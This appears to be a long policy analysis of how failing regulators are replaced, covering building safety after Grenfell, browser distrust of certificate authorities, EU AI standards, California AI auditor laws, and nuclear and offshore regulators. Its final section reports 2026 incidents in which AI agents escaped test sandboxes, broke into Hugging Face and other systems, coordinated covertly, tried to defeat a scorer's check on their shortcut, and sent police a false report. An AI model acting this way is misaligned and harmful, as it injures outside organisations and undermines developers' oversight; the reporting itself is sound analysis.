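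By September 2026, nine years after the Grenfell Tower fire, the government had only partly replaced private authority over building safety. Since 2023, developers of high-rise residential buildings in England have had to seek approval from the state's Building Safety Regulator instead of hiring a commercial inspector. The regulator became a separate body in January 2026, and its staff finished moving out of the Health and Safety Executive in June. The government intended to build its planned single regulator on this body, but still needed a new act of Parliament to do so. It had not yet published its response to the consultation on product reform, and the licensing of certifiers was still a proposal.

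The government's division of functions makes most sense on a performance-based account. It transferred approval of tall buildings to a new public regulator, but left certification in private hands because it expected a public certifier to have bad incentives of its own. Neither the Inquiry nor the government had a comparison like the Gujarat experiment to test that expectation. Many early applications to the new regulator took far longer than the intended 12 weeks, which delayed both new homes and the removal of dangerous cladding.

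The Inquiry recommended that manufacturers give the regulator a product's full testing history and show customers, on request, the results behind their claims about fire. This might do more than a change of certifier, because Arconic's certificate depended on nobody else seeing the bad results. If architects and fire engineers could read such results, a careless certifier would matter less. The government says it wants people who choose products to have free access to test results, and the regulator to have the power to demand testing information, but it has not yet legislated for either.

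### Web certificates and the browser makers

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks that the site belongs to the bank by using a digital certificate from a private company called a certificate authority. Browser makers and operating system companies keep lists of the authorities they trust, and any listed authority can vouch for almost any website. One careless authority therefore endangers people who have never visited a site it certified. Websites choose and pay the authorities, much as PIP paid TÜV Rheinland.

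When browser makers remove a certificate authority from their lists of trusted authorities, its public certificates become nearly useless, because visitors see a warning in place of the website. Browser makers have done this several times.

In 2011 an intruder broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Somebody then used the Google certificate to spy on the email of users in Iran, affecting about 300,000 internet addresses. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July but didn't tell the public. After an Iranian user reported a browser warning in late August, browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days, and it was bankrupt within a month. The Dutch government, which depended on DigiNotar for its own websites, took over the company's operations, and Microsoft delayed its update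 in the Netherlands to give officials time to switch.

Symantec was much larger, and Google said that its authorities had accounted for more than 30% of valid web certificates in 2015. In 2017 Google accused Symantec of failing to supervise partners who issued certificates in its name, and said that at least 30,000 certificates were doubtful. Symantec called this exaggerated and admitted to 127. Google phased out trust in Symantec's certificates by October 2018, which gave websites time to find another supplier, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

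Entrust lost its position as a trusted certificate authority in 2024, though its failures had no known victims. It had repeatedly issued certificates that broke the industry's rules, been slow to cancel them, and promised improvements that Google judged it hadn't delivered. Google announced in June that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from November, and Mozilla and Apple made similar decisions. Existing certificates kept working until they expired. Entrust later sold its certificate business to another authority, Sectigo.

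These cases closely fit a performance-based account. Switching was easy because many other authorities could take over the work and a website can usually replace a certificate in hours. Where switching was harder, as with Symantec, Google gave customers longer. The Entrust decision is the most impressive of the three because browser makers acted on a pattern of small breaches and broken promises before anyone was hurt. A government can rarely act that early against a chemical plant because it can't quickly replace the operator.

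Someone who favors democratic control would condemn the arrangement that produced these results, because nobody elected the browser makers. Mozilla discusses such cases on a public mailing list, where outsiders can object to its decisions but can't overrule them. Google also had a commercial interest, having announced its own certificate authority two months before it accused Symantec. The evidence against Symantec was strong enough that Google's interest probably didn't decide the matter, but in a closer case an outsider would have no good way to tell.

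The EU has since claimed some of this power. A 2024 law requires browsers to recognise website certificates from issuers that member states have approved. Hundreds of security researchers had objected that a government could use such a rule to protect a bad issuer or to spy on people's traffic. The final text lets browser makers take precautionary measures if they have well-founded concerns about a security breach. Democratic control and good results may conflict here, because a rule that gives elected governments more say could also slow the removal of an issuer that fails as DigiNotar did.

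### European standards for AI

Like older EU product laws, the AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. Their members are national standards bodies. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules.

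A provider can often assess its own high-risk system without an outside certifier, so the content of the standards matters more than it did for implants. If a committee sets a limit on how much a hiring system's error rates may differ between men and women, it also decides how much unfairness applicants must accept. The provider then measures the difference and declares that its system complies.

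*Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a conference paper, argues that the present arrangement cannot justify such decisions. It reports that more than half the members of the joint committee responsible for the standards represent corporate interests, including Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei. Taking part can be too expensive for campaign groups and academics, and the public sees little of the work. The paper accepts that a state may delegate decisions to experts, as it does with central banks. It examines whether the experts are free from vested interests, whether they reason soundly and draw on a wide range of expertise, and whether their technical authority is balanced with democratic accountability.

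Companies employ most of the engineers who know how to test these systems, so a committee without corporate members might write standards that nobody could apply. A large corporate share is therefore weaker evidence against a committee than it first appears. The objection to corporate members is strongest for choices such as the permitted difference in error rates, where technical knowledge helps predict the effects of a limit but doesn't show which effects people should tolerate. Legislators could set those limits themselves and leave only the measurement methods to the committee.

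The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency measures, including smaller drafting groups, to speed up the work. The next month the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, largely because the standards were not ready, and the EU has since postponed them.

Article 41 of the act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline, don't deliver what it asked for, or produce standards that deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It can do this only if the Official Journal doesn't already list a suitable harmonised standard and the Commission doesn't expect to list one within a reasonable time. The specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, and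 a provider that doesn't follow them has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent. If a suitable harmonised standard appears later, the Commission has to repeal the specifications it covers, so they may be only temporary.

The two main kinds of account each explain part of Article 41. Missing a deadline is a failure of results, while the fundamental rights ground lets a public body reject a standard that is technically sound and delivered on time. The decision to postpone the duties is easier to explain by results, because writing the specifications would have required expertise held mostly by companies and standards committees, and a hurried text might have been worse than a late one. The Commission used a similar power in 2022 under the medical device rules, for products such as cosmetic contact lenses, but those subjects were much narrower.

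The Commission's decision to postpone also left job applicants with less protection from faulty hiring systems in the meantime, although they had no influence over the committee's timetable. If a standards body expects an extension whenever it is late, the threat of replacement does little to hurry it. The threat would be more credible if the Commission published a date on which it would start drafting its own text.

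### Evaluators and auditors in California

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two acts on private checks of AI systems. Neither orders any developer to be checked.

SB 813 (final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) creates "independent verification organizations", AI auditors that a state agency has recognised as expert in assessing risk. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for choosing these auditors and procedures for removing them. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An auditor may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result.

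That last rule prevents the crudest form of the conflict, in which a company offers double the fee for a favourable report. But the company can still hire a different evaluator next year, so *F* remains at stake even when each fee is fixed.

The agency's procedures for suspending or terminating an evaluator's status must cover:

- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentation in its application, audit reports or disclosures;
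- conflicts of interest that impair its independence;
- inadequate records;
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

An evaluator can therefore lose its status before anyone is harmed, as Entrust did. It can also keep its status after approving a dangerous system if it honestly followed a poor standard, since most of these grounds won't apply unless the agency treats the error as a sign of incompetence. SB 813 doesn't specify what happens to an evaluator's earlier assessments after it loses its status, whereas the EU's device regulation has its nine-month rule.

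Under AB 1405, anyone selling an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must first join a public registry from 1 January 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own work, negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, or assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area at the client within the past year. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months after the audit. The final act omits that ban, so auditors can still hope for a job offer from the client after finishing the report.

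Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and an auditor may not punish an employee who does so. If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry after giving written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the finding. It can also refer the case to the state's attorney general. For licensed accountants, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. Removal is a heavier penalty than losing recognition under SB 813, because a removed auditor can't lawfully sell these audits.

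These acts came before any scandal involving an AI evaluator, so a performance-based account has little record to draw on. A democratic-control account explains them somewhat better, since the legislature has authorised the evaluators and kept the right to remove them. But developers decide whether to use an evaluator. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from SB 813's author, describes the framework as voluntary. The Standard reports that OpenAI backed both acts and called for mandatory national rules with independent assessments. The state's power to remove an evaluator would matter much more if a later law required assessments, or if the companies that signed that month's White House accord chose their outside auditors from California's lists.

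### Private regulators under public licence

An early, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final act, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a lawsuit. Fathom sponsored the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

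In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, proposed a system in which a government commission would license several competing private regulators. A developer could choose one, meet its safety standards and submit to a yearly audit. In return, victims could not sue the developer for harm that its users cause by misusing the model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private regulator could withdraw this protection from a developer that broke the rules, and the commission could revoke the licence of a negligent regulator.

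Ball thinks a single state regulator would adapt too slowly, and that lawsuits would leave the first real safety rules to judges and juries without expertise. Private regulators could hire specialists, use AI in their own monitoring and try different methods. This argument rests on performance, which is hard to measure. Developers, as the regulators' customers, could easily compare price and convenience, but would struggle to tell which regulator prevents disasters because disasters are rare. Competition would then reward low prices more reliably than safety. Ball suggests that lawmakers could later set targets, such as a maximum number of incidents, but those would help only with harms common enough to measure.

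Under his main safeguard against lax regulators, if the commission revokes a regulator's licence, every developer that regulator had certified loses protection from lawsuits, including those that did nothing wrong. Developers would therefore avoid a regulator with careless clients, much as nuclear utilities had reason to worry about one another's reactors. But if four of the five largest developers used the same regulator, revocation would expose all four at once, and the commission might hesitate to do it. Google faced a similar difficulty with Symantec and solved it by withdrawing trust gradually. The commission could similarly give blameless developers a grace period to move to another regulator, although this would also weaken their reason to avoid a lax one.

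The charge of a democratic deficit applies differently to Ball's plan than to CEN and CENELEC. A legislature would create the commission, elected officials would appoint some of its members, and the commission could revoke any private regulator's licence, so the regulators would have delegated authority. To protect the commission from political interference, however, Ball would deny it broad rulemaking powers. The public could then remove a negligent regulator but couldn't make a competent one adopt a stricter standard without passing a new law. Developers could choose among regulators, but the people at risk could not, and they would lose some of their right to sue.

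Ball's exclusions partly address this complaint. Developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, and he gives the example of a model that escapes from a company's secure environment and injures outsiders. Victims of the kind of break-in that AI agents carried out during testing in 2026 could therefore still have sued. For misuse by customers, the plan would be easier to defend if the commission chose each developer's auditor and paid it from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat. This would remove some of the competition that Ball values, but the regulators could still compete on the quality of their methods, and a strict one would no longer risk losing clients.

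## State regulators that were reformed or replaced

Ball's plan depends on a state commission to remove private regulators that fail, but state regulators fail too. The United States broke up its first nuclear regulator in 1975 and its offshore drilling regulator in 2011, and Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012. Each agency was responsible for keeping an industry safe while it or its parent ministry also promoted that industry. The reformers hoped separating the two jobs would produce stricter regulators.

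### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

Until 1954 only the federal government could develop nuclear energy in the United States. A law passed that year let private companies develop it too, and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also ran the nuclear weapons programme, responsible for both promoting and regulating commercial nuclear power. If the AEC required a costly new cooling system, reactors would be safer but harder to sell to utilities.

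The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried reform first. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists the steps. The AEC created a separate regulatory staff in 1957, gave it more autonomy in 1961, moved its director to a different town in 1963 and gave him a separate operating budget from 1971. Special boards took over licence hearings. But the same commissioners still oversaw both regulation and the AEC's other work, and they spent most of their time and money on research and military work.

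Critics complained throughout the 1960s that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. According to the NRC, which inherited the AEC's regulatory work, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that different agencies should promote and regulate it. The critics probably agreed because they wanted stricter rules, and the industry because it needed a regulator the public would believe. The AEC itself had asked for a legal separation of the two roles in 1973.

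President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, and the Atomic Energy Commission ceased to exist the following January. Congress had passed the act before any disaster at a commercial plant. The new five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the regulation of commercial reactors, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over development and weapons. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) traces how the latter agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

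### What the new commission inherited

The 1974 act required GAO to audit the NRC within five years, and GAO found the agency's performance "slow, indecisive, and cautious". The NRC still relied heavily on utilities to find their own defects, as the AEC had, and could not independently confirm that companies were building reactors properly. It sometimes reduced proposed fines to milder penalties or deliberately kept them low. Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it also saw little need for towns near reactors to prepare for an emergency.

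GAO traced much of this to the people in charge. Of the NRC's first five commissioners, one had been an AEC commissioner, one the AEC's general counsel and one a member of its staff, and a fourth had sat on its reactor safety advisory committee. The NRC's top manager had been deputy director of regulation at the AEC. Most of the early staff also came from the AEC, because reactor inspections had to continue during the changeover and the employees had a right to their jobs. GAO thought it unrealistic to expect these people to re-examine policies they had written, and it blamed the new commissioners for not ordering a review.

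The NRC had little time to review the rules it inherited. Within two months of opening, it faced cracked safety pipes at several reactors and a major fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which a worker had started with a candle while looking for air leaks. It was also hiring staff for new duties, such as regulating nuclear waste, while its offices were scattered across Washington and three Maryland towns. These demands don't excuse five years of drift, but they suggest that a successor agency should schedule the review of its inherited rules for its second or third year and have outsiders lead it.

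In a blog post, the NRC (2014) later credited the separation with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry". But the NRC was itself created by the separation, and GAO's audit was less favorable about the early years. GAO did credit the NRC with encouraging more public participation, which matters if the goal is democratic control, even if safety improved slowly.

### One head or five

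President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. The commission reported in October 1979 that some of the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional outlook still influenced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and that the NRC lacked the organisation and management to pursue safety effectively. It recommended replacing the five-member NRC with an agency under a single administrator, whom the president could appoint and dismiss.

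One argument for a single head was speed. A member of the Kemeny Commission said in Time's *Energy* that a group delays decisions while it searches for "the lowest common denominator of agreement". NRC Commissioner Victor Gilinsky partly confirmed this when he told GAO that the five commissioners disagreed so much that the chairman lacked a working majority. It is also easier to tell who is to blame for an agency's failures when one person runs it.

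GAO agreed that a single administrator would be better at setting goals, measuring progress and deciding on time, all of which the NRC had done badly. But it preferred a commission for making policy. Members with different views would have to consider one another's arguments, and their staggered five-year terms would make nuclear policy change gradually. An administrator whom the president could dismiss might make safety decisions to suit the White House's energy policy. GAO also considered having a commission make policy and a separate agency under one head license and inspect, but found no option clearly best.

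The case for a commission's independence depends on presidents leaving its members in place. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson before Hanson's term ended, although the statute lists only inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removal.

Carter kept the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to GAO, he said Congress would not support abolishing it. In *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island Remarks Announcing Actions*, Carter (1979) said he agreed fully with the Kemeny recommendations but announced a compromise. He proposed a reorganisation plan to make the chairman a real chief executive, able to choose key staff and act alone in an emergency. The plan took effect in 1980. Carter also promised a chairman from outside the agency, an independent committee to monitor progress, and a faster programme to put a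 federal inspector at every reactor site. He transferred the lead on emergencies outside the plants from the commission to the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

This compromise was reasonable because it gave the NRC much of the speed of a single head and kept the debate over policy. Carter had less success changing the people. He left office in January 1981 without installing an outsider, and Joseph Hendrie, whom he had removed as chairman after the Kemeny report, chaired the NRC again for a few months that year.

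A stronger chairman also doesn't make an agency more willing to cost a utility money. In late 2001, NRC staff suspected that parts of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio were cracking and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until mid-February. In March, workers found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner expense, though the chairman disputed this. By then the NRC had gone 27 years without any duty to promote nuclear power.

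### Japan's regulator and the ministry above it

Japan's government created the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency in 2001, during a general reorganisation, and put it inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry, so an official who had been strict with a utility might later work for the people trying to help it.

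In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an independent inquiry, which in July 2012 called the accident man-made. It found that the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could knock out all its power. TEPCO didn't prepare for one, and the agency didn't require it to. The inquiry thought that precautions American regulators had devised after the attacks of September 2001 might have prevented the accident, but the agency hadn't passed them on.

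The inquiry described the relationship between TEPCO and its regulators as regulatory capture. TEPCO knew far more about its reactors than the officials who inspected them, and it used that advantage to postpone or weaken new rules. The inquiry also warned that replacing people or renaming institutions would not solve the problem.

Its evidence on a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, suggests that separating regulators from promoters is not always enough. Japan had split the commission from a promotional body in 1978 and given it the job of checking the work of the ministry's regulators. But when the commission considered in the early 1990s whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, it asked the utilities to write the reasons for not requiring it. The commission was formally independent of the promoters, but it had a small staff and mostly advisory powers.

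In 2011 utilities disclosed that the safety agency had asked them years earlier to fill public meetings on nuclear fuel with supporters and, in one case, to plant questions.

### How the Japanese successor has done

Japan's government first proposed a new agency inside the environment ministry. Opposition parties demanded more independence, and in June 2012 the Diet created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission attached to that ministry but free to make its own decisions. Japan adopted the commission structure that the Kemeny Commission had advised the United States to abandon. The old agency stayed in charge until September, eighteen months after the accident.

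Most of the new staff came from the old agency. To weaken their ties to the industry ministry, the law barred them in principle from returning to departments that promoted nuclear power, with exceptions during the first five years. In 2014 the authority absorbed a public body of technical specialists, which gave it more of the expertise its predecessor had lacked.

In 2016, experts sent by the International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN body, praised the independence and openness of Japan's new regulator. They also found that the law gave inspectors too little freedom to enter plants when they wanted, and recommended more training and recruitment. Japan introduced a new inspection system in 2020.

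The authority has made decisions that hurt the industry. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures, including an employee's use of a colleague's pass to enter the control room. The ban lasted more than two years. In 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. These decisions are better evidence of the authority's independence than its legal form, because a captured regulator would probably have avoided them.

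The authority kept some ties to the industry ministry, however. In July 2022 former ministry officials held the top three posts in its secretariat. That summer secretariat staff met the ministry several times about letting reactors run longer, before the commissioners had discussed it in public. The commissioners approved the safety rules for longer operation by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new safety knowledge had prompted the change. In 2023 the Diet moved the limit on a reactor's operating life into an electricity law that the ministry administers. The ministry, which promotes nuclear power, now decides how long a reactor may run, though the authority can still stop an old reactor that is unsafe.

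No Japanese reactor ran between September 2013 and August 2015, while the authority applied new standards, and the country burned more imported fuel. It is unclear how much of this resulted from replacing the regulator, since a reformed agency would also have needed time to apply the same standards.

### Dividing the offshore regulator

From 1982 the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, inspected their rigs and collected the government's share of the revenue. AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026) summarises a 2008 report by the department's inspector general, which found that employees had accepted gifts, steered contracts to favoured clients, and used drugs and had sex with staff of the companies they regulated.

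Two years later the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. The national commission on the spill concluded that the combined duties had caused "a confusion of goals" and made the service more open to outside pressure (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*).

The Interior Department ordered the Minerals Management Service split up within a month of the Deepwater Horizon explosion and completed the split in October 2011. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over inspection, and a separate office collected the revenue. Both bureaus still reported to the same assistant secretary. The national commission had wanted further changes, including a safety director with a fixed term whom politicians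 could not easily dismiss.

Later audits found that much of the old practice had survived. GAO reported in 2016 that the safety bureau was still investigating accidents under procedures written before Deepwater Horizon. It also found that the bureau had reversed one of its reforms. Regional environmental staff had reported directly to headquarters since 2011, but a 2015 reorganisation put them back under the regional managers who oversaw drilling operations.

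The separation did give offshore safety a regular place in the department's meetings with its political leaders, a benefit that no audit of procedures would show. Walter Cruickshank, who worked for American offshore regulators for over 40 years, told Northey and Stevenson that the head of the safety bureau automatically attended these regular meetings. Before 2011, offshore safety had mostly come up there only after an incident. He added that a single agency could give safety the same prominence if its managers wanted to.

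### The merger of 2026

The Interior Department has since reversed the division, except for the revenue office. It announced in April 2026 that it would recombine the two bureaus, and Secretary Doug Burgum signed the final order in July (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The new Marine Minerals Administration takes over leasing, inspection and enforcement. The changeover is gradual, and the new agency's director has nine months to settle its structure.

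The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, criticises duplicate managers and computer systems in two bureaus that shared buildings and much of their work. It keeps all the safety rules adopted since 2010, requires a report on inspections within a year, and leaves revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest. The department dismisses the conflict between leasing and safety, arguing that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' operations rather than how the service was organised.

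This answer is incomplete. The companies did make the errors that caused the blowout, but a safety regulator exists to catch such errors, and the national commission thought the service's conflicting duties had made it worse at doing so. Interior could make a better argument by citing GAO's audit to show that dividing the service hadn't fixed its weaknesses. If so, merging the two bureaus may lose less than critics fear.

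Other changes make the merger riskier. Northey and Stevenson report that offshore staff have fallen from 1,500 under the Biden administration to about 1,000, and that the current administration wants to cut staff to 874 and funding by 42%. The agency must also hold more lease sales and start regulating seabed mining. Its expected director now heads the leasing bureau. When the top offshore safety official in Alaska wrote publicly that his office was too small for its work, the administration put him on leave. According to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office, three Democratic members of Congress have asked GAO to examine whether Interior is "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety.

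If accidents increase, it will be hard to tell whether the merger, the cuts or the extra drilling caused them. Inspections will give an earlier signal. Interior says it carries out more than 12,000 inspections a year on nearly 1,300 structures, so GAO could check in 2027 whether inspectors still visit as often, cite as many violations and stop as much unsafe work.

### Separation or a new body

Some reformers hold that separating conflicting duties matters more than founding a new institution. Japan is the closest thing to a test of this, because it founded a nuclear regulator in 2001 that was not separate from the promoters of nuclear power, then replaced it in 2012 with one that was. The second regulator has been stricter, but separation doesn't fully explain the difference, because the new agency was also founded in response to the Fukushima accident, had stronger legal powers and gained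 specialists in 2014.

The other cases suggest that separating regulation from promotion helps less than its supporters hope. The NRC kept the AEC's lenient habits for at least five years, and its lapse at Davis-Besse came much later. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission deferred to utilities although it had no duty to promote them. Separation removes one motive for leniency, but a regulator may still go easy on a company because it lacks the knowledge to challenge the company, fears blame for a power shortage, or has always worked that way.

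A state regulator also depends on the company it regulates for information and sometimes for money. Since the early 1990s, industry fees have paid for most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget. These fees are less corrupting than payments to a private certifier, because a utility can't take its reactor to a more lenient agency. But a regulator that relies on fees still has a small interest in keeping reactors open.

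Creating a new agency does even less by itself. The Interior Department renamed the Minerals Management Service in 2010 but took over a year to divide its leasing and safety work, and nobody credits the new name with any improvement. It is more plausible that separating these functions makes other reforms easier. A safety chief who doesn't also sell leases can refuse a permit without missing a sales target, but still needs inspectors who can tell when a permit should be refused.

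Governments can also weaken the separation between regulating and promoting a technology without merging the agencies responsible. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to consider the economic benefits of nuclear power as well as its risks. Both measures moved the NRC some way back towards promotion, though neither gave it the Atomic Energy Commission's old job of developing reactors.

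### Results, control and the speed of change

A performance-based account supports the breakup of the AEC more firmly than it supports the Kemeny recommendation of a single administrator. By 1974 the AEC had tried internal separation for 17 years, so another internal reform was unlikely to work. In 1979 Congress could get the benefits of a stronger chairman without another changeover, and GAO had compared the alternatives and couldn't say that any would do much better. A single administrator therefore didn't clearly pass Buchanan and Keohane's test of comparative benefit.

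A democratic-control account can support or oppose the Kemeny recommendation. Voters can more easily control an administrator whom the president can dismiss, because they elect the president, so someone who values control by the current majority will prefer the administrator. A commission with public hearings and fixed terms gives the president less control and Congress more. It also gives people who live near reactors more chances to be heard, which will appeal to someone who worries about citizens whom the majority ignores.

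Elected politicians had clear legal power to replace all these agencies, without having to buy them out as they might a company. How quickly they could do it depended on whose agreement they needed. The Interior secretary could divide the Minerals Management Service quickly, by order, but a later secretary used the same procedure to undo the division 15 years afterwards without a vote in Congress. Dividing the AEC took an act of Congress, which was slow to come, but the division has lasted more than 50 years. Carter couldn't get a comparable majority even after a reactor had partly melted. In Japan, the need for a parliamentary majority delayed the successor by some months but gave the opposition the chance to make it more independent.

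Browser makers stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust faster than Congress could have abolished an agency. Public control made it possible to replace regulators, but not always quickly. Its advantage was that outsiders could see and contest the decision, except where a minister made it alone.

### Whether a state has the stronger claim

After a failure, a state can argue that it should keep its power over dangerous technology because voters authorised it and because nobody else may license, inspect and punish on everyone's behalf. Adams's distinction between mandatory and permissible purposes supports this argument. Regulating reactors is mandatory for as long as they run, while a utility's aim of making money from them is only permissible. After Three Mile Island, the state therefore had a stronger claim to keep regulating reactors than any particular utility had to keep running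 one.

This argument supports the state's role, but it does not justify keeping the agency that failed. An agency has no property of its own to protect and no purpose beyond the one the legislature gave it. The legislature may abolish it without compensation, so its claim to survive is weaker than a firm's. The state's democratic mandate comes from the voters, and officials who cite it do not answer criticism of their agency.

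Replacing an agency can also protect the politicians who designed it. Congress gave the AEC its two conflicting jobs in 1954, and successive Japanese governments left the safety agency inside the industry ministry. When they abolished those agencies, the politicians corrected their own mistake, but much of the blame fell on the agencies' officials. Replacing a firm rarely protects its owners, because the successor takes their plant as well as their managers' jobs.

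The state's claim also depends on voters being able to learn what its regulators do. The Japanese agency that arranged friendly audiences for public meetings misled the people whose authority it claimed. While they believed the meetings were genuine, they had little reason to ask for another regulator.

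## AI developers after the agent incidents of 2026

An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. When AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, the companies that built the agents decided most of the response themselves, because the United States has no agency that licenses advanced AI as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors.

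### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the test, called ExploitGym, in a closed environment and with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents escaped that environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained some private data and the credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. They also copied private test material into a public dataset. In addition, they took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for later attacks.

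Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board they had set up, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the test's answers without doing the work. Their written reasoning suggests that most joined the attack to learn how the automated scorer might detect this shortcut. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

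Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. Staff traced the attack to the company's own agents on 20 July, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI opened a security investigation, repaired the faults it found and resumed testing. The leaders of that investigation did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

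### Later disclosures

Anthropic announced in July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on 9 September. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Meta has also disclosed a case in which a model reached beyond its test environment.

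By September, reporters were finding incidents that OpenAI had not announced. According to The Standard, a Reuters investigation found that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten websites for unauthorised messages earlier in the year. In the spring, the agents had also taken over a German website and turned it into a message board. Company officials had known about it for weeks without telling the public.

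Some of the later cases involved no break-in. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that in July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide, and that other Anthropic agents tried to fill in visa forms on the State Department's website. The Press Trust of India reports that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

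| Developer | Event | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models broke into three organisations' systems | From April | July |
| OpenAI | Agents took over a German website | Spring | September |
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face | July | July |
| Anthropic | A model sent police a false homicide report | July | Autumn |
| OpenAI | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September |

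### What the companies changed

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to earn rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It now monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

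Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI announced a much wider pause that covered other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits of its assignments.

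Shelving a product costs a company money, so it is better evidence of a change in priorities than an apology. The evidence is weaker in OpenAI's case because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in could have hurt the sale. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, shelving the product made people outside the company safer.

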